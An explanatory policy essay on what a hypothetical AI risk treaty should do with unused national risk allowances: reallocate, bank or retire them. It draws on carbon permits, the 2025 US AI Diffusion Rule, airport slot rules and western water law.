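# Unused national AI risk allowances: reallocation, banking or retirement

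## What a national AI risk allowance is and why shares would go unused

A national AI risk allowance is a state's share of a global limit on the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence. The idea borrows from emissions trading, in which a government caps the tonnage of a pollutant that companies may emit, divides that tonnage into permits and lets the companies trade them. Under a treaty on AI risk, governments would agree on the highest chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept over a set period, divide that chance into units, and give each state units in proportion to its population. A state would use up units whenever developers under its jurisdiction trained or ran systems dangerous enough to count.

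No treaty caps AI risk, no state holds a share of it, and there is no agreed method for estimating how likely a training run is to cause a disaster. So far there are only a handful of proposals for AI permits and a US regulation from January 2025 that set national quotas for AI chips and lasted four months. All of them count hardware or computation, and none specifies how to convert those amounts into risk.

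Most states build no frontier AI, meaning systems at or near the leading edge of capability. If shares follow population, a large part of the cap goes to countries with little immediate use for it, and the treaty's drafters have to decide what happens to the unused units. They could move them to states that would use them (reallocation), let the holder keep them for a later period (banking), or permanently remove them so that the global total falls (retirement). If the drafters wrote no rule, the units would most likely expire.

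### The cap, the shares and the gap between them

The cap, $N$, is the total number of units that the treaty issues to all states for one period. Each unit stands for a probability $r$ of catastrophe, so the permitted risk, the most that the cap allows, is $N \times r$. A state with population $p$ in a world of population $P$ receives a share of $N \times p/P$ units.

Without transfers, a state uses either its full share or the number of units its developers would want if there were no limit, whichever is smaller. The realised risk is the total number of units used across all states, multiplied by $r$. It can never exceed the permitted risk, and it is lower whenever some state wants less than its share. The unused shares account for the difference.

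Adding probabilities like this is an approximation, but the error is negligible when the probabilities are small. For a hundred independent events, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance, the probability of at least one event is 0.09995%, and simple addition gives 0.1%.

By default, unused units lapse. They expire at the end of the period, nobody receives them, and the next period's cap stays the same. If many shares go unused year after year, the world keeps running less risk than governments agreed to tolerate, even though nobody chose the lower level. Disagreement over the three rules is mostly about whether that gap is a waste or a safety margin.

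### What the published proposals would count

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, February 2026) proposes permits for the largest training runs. A regulator would identify high-stakes runs using thresholds of compute (the amount of calculation a run takes) and related signals of capability, and would cap the total compute available for them in a given period. Developers would need permits denominated in compute units, and independent evaluations would inform a risk multiplier that raises or lowers the number required. In a hypothetical example, two developers each plan a run of 100 compute units. One has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.7, so it needs 70 permits, and the other has weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs 150.

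The multiplier brings this design closer to a risk unit than any other published proposal, since two runs of equal size can cost different amounts. But the design still caps compute, and Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm". Compute may not even be a stable proxy for risk. Christoph also expects trouble deciding which runs qualify and stopping developers from splitting large jobs to stay below the threshold. The permits belong to companies, so countries without frontier developers would have no share to leave unused. They would instead receive auction revenue to pay for audit capacity and evaluation infrastructure.

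A month earlier, Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, had proposed tradable allowances for a different purpose. They want AI companies to compute more efficiently, which would cut emissions and let academics and small firms earn money by using compute sparingly. Their proposal targets deployment, and so mainly inference, the work a trained model does each time it answers a user. They estimate that OpenAI, which handles 2.5 billion prompts a day, performs around $10^{27}$ operations a year on inference alone, roughly as many as training a leading model now takes. A cap on training runs would not cover any of this inference. Catastrophic risk is a secondary concern for them, although they worry about a few companies reaching human-level AI first with no check on their power. Their design also has a clause on banking.

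Bornstein and Bedi describe two ways that carbon markets hand out free allowances. Under grandfathering, a company's allowance is its historical emissions multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, which the regulator lowers over time. Under benchmarking, the allowance depends on the company's current output and an efficiency standard for its product. Both methods tie allowances to activity, so a company that has never emitted anything and makes nothing gets no allowance, and large unused holdings are unlikely at the start. National shares based on population ignore activity. If an AI risk treaty used them, its surplus would come from that choice of formula at least as much as from the state of the AI industry. A treaty that grandfathered its shares would have far fewer unused units, but far fewer of the states that received none would be willing to sign it.

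The third proposal is the only one with national caps. It comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A" that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The United States and China strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. As quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), the scenario has countries confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones and cap their total production of robots and compute. Inside each country, permits "are sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded", and the state pays out the revenue to its citizens. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, a measure of AI hardware based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Companies want more than the cap allows, and a permit for one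 robot costs on the order of $200,000.

Sources differ on how fast these caps rise. In the scenario, countries limit robot and compute production to "only" 4x annual growth. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team published the scenario, write instead that nations cap growth at one doubling per year. They probably mean growth of the economy, since they give the doubling next to a GDP growth rate of about 85% for 2032–33. The fourfold limit applies to hardware, so it is the figure to use for the cap itself. Under either figure, the cap rises steeply, unlike the cap in a carbon market, which normally falls.

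One reviewer of the scenario expected dividing such a cap between two countries to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, and saw no natural point of compromise. The reviewer was discussing robots, where a per-capita limit would reduce China's lead over the US, and the US would object to caps based on whatever each country has when the agreement is signed. In AI chips the US is ahead, and a per-capita rule would give China about four times the US allowance because it has about four times as many people. Equal shares per person would therefore weaken each of the two leading powers in the field where it is strongest, which is a reason to doubt that either would propose them.

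### National quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

The nearest precedent for national shares is an American export control. On 13 January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could buy none, and all other countries, including India, Switzerland and Yemen, were placed in a middle tier with a quota.

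The rule, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), set a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance per country for 2025 to 2027. CSIS converts that to 49,901 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $1.25 billion. BIS would presume to approve licence applications within the quota and would refuse those above it. A country that gave the US government certain assurances could have its quota raised by up to 100%. Otherwise all the quotas were the same size, so the amount per person varied greatly with population.

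Each country's quota was cumulative over the three years, so a country that imported no chips in 2025 could still import its full amount in 2027. The regulation did not settle what would happen to quota still unused after 2027. The paragraph that creates the allocations gives a country no right to sell unused quota or carry it forward, and does not assign it to anyone else. It provides only for an annual review of allocations for subsequent years, and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that the bureau had set no figures for those years.

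The quota also limited a stock. BIS defined it as the permitted installed base, meaning all the chips licensed to a destination since the start of 2025, and chips keep working after the year in which they arrive. If BIS had raised the cumulative ceiling in 2028, a country that had bought little would have kept its unused quota without a banking clause. Unused units of a risk allowance issued afresh each year, by contrast, carry over only if an explicit rule allows it. The regulation did contain one annual limit. A single buyer could import up to 26.9 million units of processing performance per calendar year, about 1,700 H100-equivalents, without a licence. The count restarted every January, so any unused amount effectively lapsed.

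Companies that passed a US security review got their own allocations, and BIS explains that chips shipped to them did not count against the host country's quota. An American cloud company could have filled data centres in Malaysia without using any of Malaysia's quota, so an unused national share does not necessarily mean that a country has little AI activity.

Commerce announced on 12 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, three days before the main requirements were due to take effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement. The quotas are therefore an example of how one government wrote national limits for AI hardware, but they did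 not last long enough to show how many countries would have left theirs unused.

### Why a few states would do most of the using

The best guide to that is where the hardware is. In early 2025, the United States alone had over 50% of the world's AI data centre capacity, and the top tier as a whole had more than 75%, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by CSIS. The US has about 4% of the world's population, so a per-capita formula would give it about 4% of the units even though it hosts over half of the capacity.

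Those shares are now almost two years old, and much has been built since, but the plans at the time showed a similar pattern. North America's planned capacity through 2027 was about four times that of Asia-Pacific, and also about four times that of Europe and the Middle East combined. Only four countries in the middle tier, which includes most of the world, had more than one gigawatt planned.

Chip supply is even more concentrated. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, says that only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the US, China or states closely tied to one of them. It adds that no other country "really has the ability to do much with AI", and that Plan A includes the rest of the world as near-observers, mainly as a nice gesture. High costs also keep the field small. Bornstein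 and Bedi estimate that competing with the industry leaders would take tens of billions of dollars in chips, plus several billion a year to run them.

The blog's verdict is too strong, at least as a guide to how many units would go unused. CSIS lists several middle-tier countries with serious plans. Malaysia was on course for about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, up from 100 megawatts in 2023, and India had about 3 gigawatts planned. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia and Brazil also had large ambitions. CSIS expected middle-tier governments to respond to the quotas by using them in full, and perhaps by pooling them with their neighbours. The rescission left that forecast untested, but it is easy to believe, because governments that might lose an unused share have a reason to find a use for it.

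The quotas also caused resentment. Their defenders pointed out that few of the affected countries had ever been serious contenders in AI. CSIS answered that telling a country it may not try is very different from telling it that it was never going to win. A government may therefore care a good deal about units it doesn't plan to use, and drafters who assume idle shares are worthless to their holders are likely to misread the negotiation.

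How many units go unused would also depend on which activities use up units and which country's units a project uses. If the treaty counted only the largest training runs, as Christoph's permits would, only a handful of developers would use units and nearly every other share would be idle. If it counted inference too, any country with big data centres would need some units. Projects abroad raise the second issue. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. That capacity would use up Malaysia's share if it were counted where the machines are, but China's if it were counted in the company's home state, leaving Malaysia's share free. The AI Diffusion Rule used both tests, restricting exports by destination and by the location of the buyer's headquarters.

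### An example with four states

An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the problem. The world has four states. A and B have large AI industries, C has a modest one, and D has none. The treaty issues 100 units a year, each equal to a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, so the permitted risk is 0.1% a year, or 1 in 1,000. The population shares of A and B are close to those of the United States and China, but the figures for desired use are not based on real data.

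| State | Share (units) | Desired use | Used without transfers | Desired but not covered | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 50 | 4 | 46 | 0 |
| B | 17 | 40 | 17 | 23 | 0 |
| C | 19 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 95 | 26 | 69 | 74 |

A and B use all their units while their developers still have many projects left. C uses only 5 because it wants no more, and D uses none. The world uses 26 units, for a realised risk of 0.026% a year (about 1 in 3,850), roughly a quarter of what the treaty permits.

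The four states together want to use 95 units, slightly less than the cap of 100, so A and B are short only because of how the treaty divides the cap. Under lapse, C's 14 spare units and D's 60 expire at the end of the year. The treaty then issues another 100 units in the same proportions, and if nobody's plans have changed, 74 of those will expire as well.

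## The case for giving unused shares to states that would use them

In the four-state example, 74 units expire every year while developers' projects in A and B need 69 more units than those countries hold. A use-it-or-lose-it rule would take the spare units from C and D and give them to A and B. Of the three rules, this one would quickly produce the most AI activity and the most risk. Its defenders point out that governments accepted that much risk when they agreed to the cap.

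### What idle units cost

Governments would presumably set the cap by weighing the danger of AI against what they hope to gain from it, such as new drugs, faster science and cheaper goods. If the world uses only 26 of the 100 units, people go without benefits that those governments thought worth the risk. The blocked projects could be very valuable. Any cap that binds will create a price of some kind, which roughly measures what one more project would have earned. The $200,000 robot permit in *AI 2040* is a forecaster's guess at one such price.

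Idle units can also keep newcomers out. The United Arab Emirates has about 11 million of the world's 8 billion people, so a per-capita formula would give it little more than 0.1% of the units, however many data centres it builds. It would need units from other countries. Most holders with no use for their units would presumably sell them if the treaty allowed it, so a compulsory rule would be needed only for those that refuse. A government might wait for the price to rise, or it might keep its units idle to keep a rival's AI industry small.

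Reallocation could also help keep A and B in the treaty. They would create nearly all the risk, so a treaty without them is worth little. Without reallocation, their governments would have to explain to developers why 69 units' worth of projects cannot go ahead while 74 units expire. If the two states left, they would together use 90 units a year straight away, and no rule would stop them from using 200 later. A looser limit that A and B obey may well be safer than a tighter one they abandon. This is probably the strongest argument for reallocation, although it depends on how close A and B are to leaving, which both have an incentive to exaggerate.

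### How a use-it-or-lose-it rule would work

The rule has five parts:

1. The drafters write a use test, which defines what counts as using a unit and how much of its share a state must use. They could require all of it or a fraction such as 80%.
2. They set a deadline for passing the test.
3. A state that misses the deadline forfeits units. It may lose only the current year's spare units, or it may also lose its claim to the same share in future years.
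4. The treaty's secretariat collects the forfeited units in a pool.
5. The secretariat divides the pool among the states that apply, in proportion to some measure (pro rata), by auction or according to need.

The deadline for states to commit their units to named projects or lose them has to fall well before the end of the year. If the secretariat waited until December, C's and D's units would be about to expire and A and B would have no time to use them. It could reissue the units in January, but then states could use up to 174 units in a year with a cap of 100. A deadline in September, for example, would avoid both problems.

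Under such a rule, C forfeits 14 units and D forfeits 60. A takes 46 from the pool, B takes 23, and the last 5 expire because no state wants them. Total use rises from 26 units to 95, and the realised risk rises from 0.026% a year to 0.095%, or about 1 in 1,050, which is still within the permitted risk. The four states would also have used 95 units without a treaty, so the cap would not restrain any of them that year. Defenders of the rule can reply that demand in A and B will grow, and that the cap will start to bind once total demand passes 100.

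The secretariat's method of dividing the pool matters only when states request more units than are available. Suppose C and D had left 42 units instead of 74. If the secretariat shares them in proportion to requests, A gets 28 and B gets 14. If it shares them in proportion to population, B gets all 23 it requested and A gets the other 19. Sharing by request encourages states to inflate their requests, since A could raise its portion from 28 units to over 33 by asking for twice as many as it needs. An auction makes exaggeration expensive, but it favours the richest bidders. Allocation by need could put medical research ahead of advertising, but somebody would have to judge the competing claims, and every applicant would try to present its project as medical research.

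### Airport slots and the flights airlines make to keep them

Busy airports have reallocated unused slots for decades. A slot is permission to take off or land at a set time, and in Europe *Council Regulation (EEC) No 95/93* (1993) governs who gets one. As the European Commission (2011) summarised the rule, an airline that uses a series of slots at least 80% of the time in a season keeps it for the next corresponding season. If the airline falls short, the slots go into a pool, and new entrants get priority for half of them. At the time, 89 airports in countries under the regulation were full enough to need such coordination.

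An airline can keep a slot for as long as it passes the test, so failing once can mean losing far more than one season's flights. Fortune (2022) reported that carriers run nearly empty flights, which the press calls "ghost flights", because they might otherwise lose their slots to waiting rivals.

Covid-19 made this nuisance a policy problem. A European Commission document on slot relief says the EU suspended the rule completely from 1 February 2020 to 27 March 2021. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2022) gives the environmental harm of ghost flights as the reason for the last extension. The Commission then proposed a threshold of 40% (Soone, 2022, *'Ghost flights'*), and the EU's legislators settled on 50% for summer 2021. The Commission later noted that the requirement was in practice only 25%, because airlines could hand back up to half of their series before the season and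 then had to use only half of the rest. The threshold rose to 75% in October 2022, and Wired-Gov's *MEPs revamp pandemic relief measures for aviation sector* gives summer 2023 as the date for returning to 80%.

The number of ghost flights is disputed. In the winter of 2021–22, Lufthansa told DW, in *EU airlines seek relief to avoid 'ghost flights'*, that it had cut 33,000 flights but still had to operate 18,000 with weak demand to keep its slots. Greenpeace assumed that other airlines behaved as Lufthansa did and estimated 2.1 million tonnes of CO2 for the whole European market, CNN reported. A senior Commission official told reporters, including RTÉ, that no airline had supplied evidence of any empty flights. The airports' trade body, in ACI EUROPE's *EU rules on airport slot thresholds offer protection for airlines* (2022), saw no viable reason for them with the slot-use threshold at 50%.

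Neither Lufthansa nor the airports are neutral, since Lufthansa wanted a looser rule and airports earn money when planes fly. Lufthansa also insisted that its flights were open for booking and not empty. But a use test can cause waste even when no plane is empty. Lufthansa said it would fly thousands of services that it would otherwise have cancelled, to protect its claim to airport slots in future seasons.

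In 2026 Britain tried a milder version. After war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz and raised fuel costs, new regulations let airlines return up to 10% of their slots, in two batches, without losing their claim to them the following year. Under guidance from ACL (2026), the company that allocates slots at British airports, returned slots go back into the pool for other airlines to use in that season only. The government had first planned to forbid anyone from using them, which would have saved some jet fuel. According to the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Airports Slot Allocation (Alleviation of Usage Requirements) Regulations* (2026), airlines and airports disagreed about the relief but broadly agreed that the ban should be dropped. The Department dropped it, judging that the wasted capacity would cost more than the fuel was worth.

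That decision, which favoured reallocation, is close to the one the drafters of an AI risk treaty would face. But it rested on comparing the value of a flight with the harm done by its fuel. With AI risk, the harm to be weighed is a chance of catastrophe, so the answer could easily be different.

Airlines made little use of the British scheme. ACL's *Utilisation of the UK Governments alleviation related to fuel Situation (NS26)* (2026) shows that by mid-October they had returned 7,564 of 970,278 summer slots, or 0.8%, when they could have returned almost 10%. A few carriers from the region returned nearly all the slots a batch allowed. At Heathrow, Middle East Airlines returned all 42 slots permitted in the first batch, and Qatar Airways returned 176 of 177 in the second. Most other airlines probably had little need for relief, since they can leave 20% of their slots unused anyway and the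 UK government's *Government sets out plans to protect summer holidays from disruption* (2026) reported no immediate fuel shortage in May. The low return rate is therefore weak evidence of how C and D would behave, because those states have units to spare.

Protecting the holder's claim disadvantages newcomers. They can borrow a returned slot for a season but cannot build a lasting schedule on it, which the Department lists among the scheme's main drawbacks. ACI EUROPE had warned during the pandemic that long waivers would let established airlines consolidate their holdings. All nine airports that answered the British consultation opposed the 2026 relief. Gatwick challenged it in court and lost on 9 July, according to Clyde & Co's *No Landing for Gatwick's Challenge* (2026). The firm represented the airlines' trade association in the case. The EU was stricter that year. The Irish Times' *EU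 tells airlines to pay passengers for fuel-linked cancellations* (2026) reported that airlines cancelling because of high fuel prices would risk their slots, although the European Commission's *Protecting passengers and helping EU transport navigate Middle East crisis* (2026) allowed exemptions where an airport had trouble getting fuel.

### Water rights in the western United States

Water law in the American West has a longer record. Under the doctrine of prior appropriation, whoever first takes water from a river and puts it to beneficial use gets a right to that amount, and in a drought older rights come before newer ones. A holder who stops using the water can lose the right. The usual period is five consecutive years, according to Koehl's *Partial forfeiture of water rights*, and many states take only the unused part.

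Yoder (2024), in *Use it or Lose it*, models why forfeiture makes sense at first and causes trouble later. Settlers arrive in a river basin one after another, and each has to dig ditches to establish a claim. Without forfeiture, early arrivals claim more water than they can use, dig more ditches than they need, and sell the surplus years later to farmers who would otherwise hold insecure junior rights. Forfeiture discourages this speculation. Once people have claimed nearly all the water, there is little speculation left to prevent, but holders still have a reason to pour water on their fields so that nobody can accuse them of not using it. Yoder's model is work in progress, but it fits the history. States across the West adopted forfeiture when the region was thinly settled, and their legislatures now often consider bills to abolish it.

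Holders can fear losing a water right far more than the law warrants. Colorado treats a right as abandoned only if the holder has not used it for ten years and clearly intends to give it up, yet On Land's *Is use it or lose it an absolute* describes a common belief that holders must divert the full amount to be safe. Diverting too much may count as waste. The National Law Review's *The Purposeful Tension Within the Doctrine of Beneficial Use* also reports that holders avoided conserving water because they feared losing whatever they saved.

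Forfeiture can also discourage trade. In *Does the "Use it or lose it" doctrine have teeth?*, Yourek, Haller and colleagues (2024) studied Washington State's records from 1967 to 2019 for water rights whose holders had asked to change the place or purpose of use. Such a request prompts officials to check whether the holder has been using the water. As a result, officials reduced about 10% of the changed rights until 1999 and 35% from 2001. Yourek and colleagues attribute much of this increase to extra staff and stricter court rulings. When officials reduced a right, they removed between 36% and 49% of its volume on average, depending on the region. Since selling water can require such a change, a farmer with water to spare may find it safer to keep quiet than to sell, which keeps the water from the people forfeiture was meant to help.

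States have softened the rule in several ways. *Millview County Water District v. State Water Resources Control Board* (Rose, 2016) explains that a California court held that the oldest rights stay intact until there is a "clash of rights", meaning that somebody else claims the water. Other states have exempted certain kinds of non-use and set up conservation programmes. Beneficial use can now include leaving water in the stream for the ecosystem, so a holder with the right kind of permit can meet the test without taking any water out.

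### What a use test would do to AI risk

The best argument for forfeiture in Yoder's model is that it stops people from claiming too much. That argument does not carry over to national AI risk allowances, because a state's share would depend on its population and no government could enlarge it by building data centres. The treaty would also issue every unit on the first day, and that is the stage at which forfeiture does the least good and causes the most waste. Forfeiture could still serve the much narrower purpose of dealing with a holder that refuses to sell.

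The waste could be serious if the treaty copied the airport rule and a state had to use 80% of its share every year or lose it permanently. D has no AI industry, but its 60 units might be valuable one day, so it would have a reason to use 48 of them now. C would have to use 16 units, although it wants only 5. If both did this and A and B used their own shares in full, the world would use 85 units, 59 of them only to satisfy the rule. Realised risk would rise from 0.026% to 0.085% a year. A and B would still be 69 units short, so the treaty would have added most of the risk that reallocation would add, without allowing any of the blocked projects to run.

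D could do this by inviting foreign companies to train dangerous systems on its territory, or by paying for a national model that nobody needs. The companies would most likely come from A or B, so some of this use would be real work moved abroad, and the waste would be smaller than 59 units. How much smaller depends on which country's units a foreign project uses.

Airlines that fly near-empty planes to keep their slots waste fuel, and farmers who flood fields to keep their water rights waste water, but the airport and the river authority still achieve most of their aims. A treaty meant to limit catastrophic risk would be encouraging that risk if it led states to use their shares just to avoid losing them.

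Drafters can avoid most of this by taking only the current year's spare units and leaving the state's claim to future shares intact. D would then receive 60 new units every January whatever it did with the old ones, and would gain nothing from an unneeded training run. The British scheme of 2026 protects airlines' claims in much the same way. A government that wants to keep units from a rival could still commit its share to a sham project before the September deadline, so inspectors would have to tell sham projects from real ones.

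### Paying the holder or counting restraint as use

Defenders of reallocation have two reasonable replies to the charge that use tests reward waste. One is to pay the states that give up unused units. If A and B pay for the units they take from the pool and the money goes to C and D, then C and D earn income by leaving units unused. Compulsory purchase of land for a railway is similar, since the owner cannot block the line but is paid the value of the field. As long as D's future shares are safe, even a small payment is better for D than spending money on a project it doesn't want. If forfeiture were permanent, the payment would also have to cover the value of the units in every later year, which neither side could know.

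An auction might not raise the money. In the example, 74 units are available and demand is only 69, so A and B don't need to outbid each other and the price falls to whatever minimum the treaty sets. The drafters would have to choose that minimum, and A and B would object to paying for units that D was never going to use. Payment also leaves the world's total use at 95 units, unless the treaty includes a further measure such as retiring a fraction of each transfer.

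The other reply, borrowed from water law, is to count restraint as a use. An idle unit does lower the risk for everyone, much as water left in a river benefits people downstream. But if every idle unit counts as used, no state can fail the test and the pool stays empty. Western water law avoids this problem because each right specifies the use it covers, so a holder cannot declare afterwards that unused water was meant to protect fish. A treaty could similarly let states register units as reserved for safety before the deadline, and pool any units neither registered nor committed to a project. If D registered its 60 units and C did nothing, A and B would share C's 14, and total use would be 40 units instead of 95.

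The two replies are in tension, because the more the treaty pays for surrendered units, the more money a state gives up by reserving them for safety. D may be a poor country that cannot easily turn the payment down. Using both replies would at least leave the decision with D, but it would also make the rule much less compulsory than the one its defenders started with.

### Does an unused share still belong to its holder?

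The US Clean Air Act created tradable allowances for sulphur dioxide from power plants in 1990, but gave their holders little protection. The U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units* describes each allowance as a limited authorisation that "does not constitute a property right", and preserves the government's power to end or limit it. However, a plant that closes generally keeps its allocation under the same section, and owners can carry unused allowances forward. The statute is therefore a good precedent for a power to take allowances back, but offers little support for using that power just because allowances are unused.

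The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set emission targets for industrialised countries, is closer to national shares. In the UNFCCC's *Principles, nature and scope of the mechanisms*, member governments recognised that the protocol had not given those countries "any right, title or entitlement to emissions of any kind". They later agreed to remove some of countries' surplus units.

Neither text settles the matter for AI. The Clean Air Act governs companies that answer to a national government, but states have no such authority above them. If a treaty contains a forfeiture rule from the start, every member consents to the rule by joining, even if it later objects to losing its units. Adding the rule ten years later would be much harder to justify to a state that had joined on other terms. Even the original consent may not mean very much, because a country without AI companies would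 have to choose between a treaty with forfeiture and no treaty, and would face the danger from other countries' AI in both cases.

The opposing view is that an equal share belongs to its holder whether or not the holder uses it. People have a vote because they are equal members of a community, and if they abstain, their unused votes are not given to others. If states receive units in proportion to population because every person has an equal claim, then D's 60 units belong to D whatever the size of its AI industry. Kyoto's negotiators gave this idea some recognition. After denying any entitlement, a UNFCCC draft of the same decision calls on industrialised countries to cut emissions in a way that narrows per-capita differences. That falls well short of giving anyone an equal share, let alone one that holders keep if they do not use it.

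The comparison with voting is imperfect because an abstainer's unused ballot does not prevent anyone else from voting, whereas D's idle units can block a project in A that might have produced a vaccine. If equality is the reason for dividing the cap by population, it may require only that D share in the value of its units, not that D be able to keep them out of use. Paying D for the units would give it that share.

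But D's people also bear the risk. They make up 60% of the population in the example, so they would be 60% of the victims if a catastrophe harmed everyone alike. Reallocation more than triples that danger, while the new projects and most of the profits are in A and B. A and B can answer that D accepted a risk of up to 0.1% a year when it signed the treaty, but D can reply that the treaty gave it 60 of the 100 units and that it never expected anyone else to use them. Payment would compensate D for a lost asset, but a government that joined mainly to keep the danger down would want the right to refuse the money.

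## The case for letting states save unused shares for later years

A state that does not want the money could keep its units instead. Under a banking rule, C's 14 spare units and D's 60 stay in their accounts after December, and each government can use its own in any later year on top of that year's new share. Nobody takes units from the holder, so there is no dispute over ownership, and the world still uses only 26 units this year. The drawback is that a treaty with banking limits the total risk over many years but no longer limits the risk in any single year.

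### What states gain from saving

Letting states save unused units gives them a reason to hold back. Suppose state B's developers plan a marginal project that needs 10 units. If unused units expire in December, B's government gains nothing by postponing the project, but if B can save them, it can use the 10 units next year on something better.

Saving also lowers the cost of the cap, because demand for AI projects will probably vary from year to year. Under a fixed annual limit, a project worth $1 million per unit might go ahead in a quiet year, while one worth $3 million per unit has to wait in a busy year. Saving a unit from the quiet year for the busy one gains close to $2 million without adding to total use. Simulations of carbon markets support this. *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits* (Hasegawa and Salant, 2015) reviews one in which banking made permit prices less volatile and left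 society better off than the same scheme without it.

Saving would also reduce the rush to use units before they expire. When units expire at the end of December, a government with some to spare loses nothing by using them on a dangerous project of trivial value. A government that could save them for later years would have reason to approve the project only if it was worth more than the units' later use.

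Countries that expect to develop AI late have the clearest interest in saving. C currently wants 5 of its 19 units. If its developers wanted 30 a year from year six, C would be 11 short every year, and the 70 units it had saved by then would cover the gap for a little over six years without purchases from countries that started earlier. But saving would not help a small country with big ambitions, such as the United Arab Emirates, whose share would be too small to leave a surplus.

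### Five years of saving in the four-state example

If nobody's plans change, C saves 14 units a year and D saves 60. After five years they hold 70 and 300, or 370 between them. The treaty then issues its usual 100 units, so states can use up to 470 in year six. If they used them all, the risk in that year would be 0.47%, or about 1 in 213, nearly five times the annual level governments agreed to. The world would have used 130 units over the first five years and 470 in the sixth, which adds up to the 600 the treaty issued. That total is reassuring only if a saved unit carries the same risk when a state uses it later, which is far from certain.

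The 370 units might never matter. If states cannot transfer units, A and B will keep using 4 and 17 a year, whatever C and D have saved. D's ordinary share of 60 is already more than the 50 units that A's large AI industry wants, so D would need its savings only if it built an industry bigger than A's. If D never develops AI, its balance will grow by 60 units a year, but the outcome will be the same as if unused units lapsed.

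If states could sell their unused units, A and B could at first cover their shortage of 69 units from the 74 that C and D have spare each year. Saved units would become valuable once total demand exceeded 100 units, which could happen quickly. If demand grew fourfold a year, as the hardware caps do in *AI 2040*, the 95 units that states want today would become 380 after one year and 1,520 after two. D could then sell its 300 saved units for a good price, and A and B would use them while their AI industries were growing fastest.

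### Why the price of a saved unit follows the interest rate

Once states can sell units, saving one is an investment. Suppose a unit costs $100 today and a safe deposit earns 5% a year. If traders expect the unit to sell for $110 next year, they buy now and hold. Their buying raises today's price, and their planned sales lower the price expected next year, until the expected rise is 5%. If they expect only $103, a holder does better to sell the unit and deposit the money, so nobody saves. So for traders to keep holding saved units, the expected price must rise at the interest rate. This is Hotelling's rule, which also applies to oil left in the ground. In real markets, holders also want compensation for risk, so the expected rise may differ somewhat.

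Borrowing, the reverse of saving, lets a state use units from a future year's share now and give them back later. Rubin (1996), in *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing*, let companies run a negative balance as long as they cleared it by the end of the programme. If companies can both save and borrow, the price rises at the interest rate throughout. If they can only save, the price rises more slowly whenever they would like to borrow.

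Borrowing is more dangerous than saving, although the two look symmetrical in the model. If states can only save, their total use up to any date cannot exceed the number of units issued by then. Borrowing lets them exceed that limit, so safety depends on the borrower cutting back later. A state that owes 50 units might leave the treaty before repaying them, and repayment could not undo a catastrophe caused by the extra projects.

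Pollution schemes have mostly been cautious about borrowing. The US sulphur dioxide programme allowed unlimited saving but no borrowing. The Waxman-Markey climate bill, which passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but never became law, would have let companies borrow permits from two to five years ahead if they paid interest. *A General Equilibrium Approach to Carbon Permit Banking* (Dubois, Sahuc and Vermandel, 2025) also allows saving but prohibits borrowing in its model of an economy becoming climate-neutral by 2050.

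### How many later units a saved unit should buy

Most schemes return one unit for each unit saved. Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, showed that this can cause more harm than necessary. If companies can move permits freely between years, the price has to rise at the interest rate. The lower price in the early years gives companies less reason to cut pollution, so they pollute more then. But if a tonne does the same damage and costs the same to avoid in every year, it would be better to spread pollution evenly.

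Their remedy is to change the exchange rate between years, $\theta$, which is the number of year-two units a state gets for each unit it saves. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the harm, in money, from using one more unit in year one and year two, and let $i$ be the interest rate.

1. In each year the price should equal the harm, so that a project goes ahead only if it is worth more than the harm it does. That means $p_1 = d_1$ and $p_2 = d_2$.
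2. A holder who sells a unit now gets $p_1$. A holder who saves it gets $\theta p_2$ a year later, which is worth $\theta p_2/(1+i)$ today. Both choices have to pay equally well if some holders are to sell and others to save.
3. Setting the two equal and replacing the prices with the harms gives $\theta = (1+i)\,d_1/d_2$.

If the interest rate is 5% and the harm per unit stays the same, $\theta$ is 1.05. A saver gets back 1.05 units for each unit saved, a borrower owes 1.05 for each unit borrowed, and the price stays flat. If a unit does 20% more harm in year two, $\theta$ falls to 0.875, so a saver gets back less than one unit for each unit saved. *Intertemporal Permit Trading for Stock Pollutants with Uncertainty* (Tarui, 2002) derives a more general formula that gives the same $\theta$ for a pollutant that clears between the two periods. $\theta$ is higher for a pollutant that lingers,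 because a unit used early does damage in both periods.

Kling and Rubin's fix works only to the extent that harm is proportional to use and constant over time. Proportional harm is plausible for AI risk, since the treaty defines every unit as the same small probability. It is much less plausible that the harm stays constant over time.

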